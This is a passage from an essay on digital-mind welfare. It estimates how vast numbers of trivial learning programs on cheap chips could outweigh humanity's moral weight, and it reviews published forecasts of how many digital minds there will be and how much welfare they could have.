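| 0.188 | 5.7 million | 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 3,400 | 2.3 million |
| 1 | 0.02 | 340 billion |
| 1.25 | 0.00006 | 130 trillion |

A large data centre has far more than 1,400 AI chips, so with the gentlest exponent in the table, one company could outweigh humanity by filling some of its machines with trivial programs. With an exponent of 1 or more, nobody could do this in the foreseeable future. (On integrated information theory the programs themselves would add nothing.)

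Much cheaper hardware would also work. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) describes a typical microcontroller with about 128 kilobytes of working memory that runs at tens of megahertz. This memory could hold about 26,000 of the learners, and at 50 megahertz the microcontroller could update each one about 200 times a second. With an exponent of 0.188 and a 1% credence, this one-dollar device would have the same expected weight as three people.

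This is hard to believe about a washing machine's controller, and Rethink Priorities' researchers reject such extrapolations. But anyone who extends the gentle slope to simple software has to accept figures like these.

Small devices can also run less trivial learners. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) describes a program that learned the video game Pong on a circuit board measuring 4.5 by 2.5 centimetres, with 512 kilobytes of memory. The board also ran the game. The program received the screen as two images of 32 by 32 pixels and could move its paddle up or down or do nothing. It practised for 500,000 steps, learning from each experience as it arrived and then discarding it. Learning programs often store past experiences and train on them repeatedly, but a million such images would take up about a gigabyte.

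Nobody has an obvious reason to fill a chip with 50 billion copies of a four-number program, but simple learners could become common as parts of other things. Researchers have already used reinforcement learning in computer systems to decide which memory request to handle first or which data to keep in the cache. If every chip sold in a year contained one such learner, there would be about 125 new ones for each person on Earth, and few buyers would know they had them.

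### Do copies, speed and idle time count?

All these totals depend on the assumption that 50 billion copies of a program have 50 billion times the welfare of one. Bostrom's Duplication thesis supports this if each copy runs independently, but under Unification identical experiences count only once.

Unification would be an unusually strong defence against swamping by very simple systems, because they can have so few different experiences. A thermostat has three states, so all the thermostats in the world would have at most three experiences between them at any moment. The four-number learner has four one-byte values, two states and two actions, which allow about 17 billion combinations. That is the most different learners there could be at once, however many chips were running. At a 1% credence, that many learners would have about 2% of humanity's weight, even if each had the full human welfare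 range.

This defence doesn't depend on any scaling law, but it is fragile. Each byte added to the program multiplies the possible combinations by 256, so four more bytes would raise the limit to about 7 × 10^19. Unification also faces Bostrom's objections, and someone who gives Duplication a 10% chance still has to give each copy a tenth of its full weight.

Speed creates a different problem, because its effect depends on how welfare accumulates. If welfare accumulates with each update, a learner that runs twice as fast has twice as much welfare per hour but uses twice as much computing power. A chip's total welfare then depends on how many updates it performs, regardless of which learners they are for. If welfare instead accumulates with clock time, running a learner faster adds no welfare per hour. Participants in Caviola and Saad's (2025) survey, *Futures with Digital Minds*, raised both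 possibilities for more advanced minds.

If welfare is counted by clock time, an operator could increase total welfare a hundredfold by running every learner at a hundredth of its speed and using the spare capacity to run a hundred times as many. Repeating this would eventually produce as many programs as memory could hold, each updating once a year. It seems more plausible that a program that does almost nothing feels almost nothing. Counting updates instead avoids this problem, and also assigns no welfare to a program while it sits unused on a disk.

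An idle thermostat is a less clear case. If experience accompanies information states, as Chalmers proposes, a thermostat has an experience for as long as it stays in one state. But a thermostat that switches a few times an hour has very little experience if experience requires a change of state.

### What the forecasts count

The main published forecasts of digital minds leave out systems as simple as these. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) defines digital minds as AI systems that look like natural candidates for moral concern, based on five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to deal with a complex environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. A system needn't have all five traits or be conscious to qualify.

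Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. The first is to list possible uses, such as virtual friends, tutors and office workers, and estimate how many customers would adopt each. The second is to project the supply of AI chips and assume that a small share of their computing power goes to digital minds.

| Year | Median estimate from uses | Moderate estimate from chips (0.01% of computing power) |
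|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 532 million |

Shiller concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. The uncertainty is large, and the 95% range for the estimate based on uses extends up to 2.3 billion for 2030 and 20 billion for 2035.

In these estimates, one model on one group of chips counts as a hundred virtual friends if it plays that role for a hundred users. This makes sense for companions, because each has a separate relationship with a person, but it doesn't help us count a learner inside a processor, which has no relationship with anyone. Shiller also considers counting basic operations, which avoids having to decide where one individual ends and another begins. For welfare, counting operations amounts to assuming an exponent of 1.

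How long each mind runs also matters. Shiller leaves out minds that people create but never use, and expects a virtual friend to run for about six hours a week. If all 253 million minds in the 2035 estimate ran that little, only about nine million would be running at any one time, on average.

Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts to forecast the welfare capacity of digital minds rather than their number. They defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience, and told participants to assume that the first would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median respondent expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a thousand people within one year of the first, a million within two years, a billion within five and a trillion within ten. A minority expected much slower growth, and the mean for a billion was 89 years, excluding people who answered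 "never." Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who already consider digital minds likely or important.

The survey's instructions limited participants to minds with roughly human welfare capacity or more, because people disagree so much about large populations of minds with very little. This makes the forecast easier to interpret, but it excludes the minds that the swamping problem is about. One respondent objected that "proto" digital minds with smaller welfare ranges would probably come first, and would match humanity's total within a year or two of appearing. That is one person's guess, but the fixed-budget rule shows why the exclusion could matter so much.

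Shiller's chip estimate measures computing power by how many copies of Llama-2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, the chips could run. A model a billionth that size would have seven parameters, close to the four-number learner. If the computing power needed to run a model fell in proportion to its size, the hardware for 532 million digital minds in 2035, which is 0.01% of the total in the estimate, could run about 5 × 10^17 tiny learners, or one for every 900 soil nematodes. The total could run about eleven for every nematode.

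People will probably not use computing power to run huge numbers of simple machines. Shiller expects demand to limit the number of digital minds more than computing power does, and many tasks need no more than a few capable systems. But Shiller thinks that if computing power became plentiful, people might run large numbers of minds that each contributed only a little to a big project. Unlikely scenarios with huge numbers of simulated beings or AI workers have the most influence on the expected number of digital minds, though not on the median.

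Grilo suggests that people who care about invertebrates should watch for simple AI agents or algorithms, the digital counterpart of soil animals and microbes. A thousand sophisticated digital minds per person would be eight trillion, far fewer than the nematodes in the soil, so they would dominate total welfare only if each had a much larger welfare range than a nematode. Simple programs could be about as numerous as nematodes. Grilo adds that the digital minds with the most total welfare may not speak any human language, in which case asking them how they feel would not help.

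People could avoid creating most of these programs without giving up much, which is not true of nematodes. An engineer who worried about learners inside processors could often use a fixed rule instead, or one larger learner in place of a thousand small ones. Other people might have an incentive to create more of them. If a public body weighed policies by expected welfare and used a gentle scaling exponent, anyone with enough chips could change its decisions by running trillions of programs that fared better under one policy than another.
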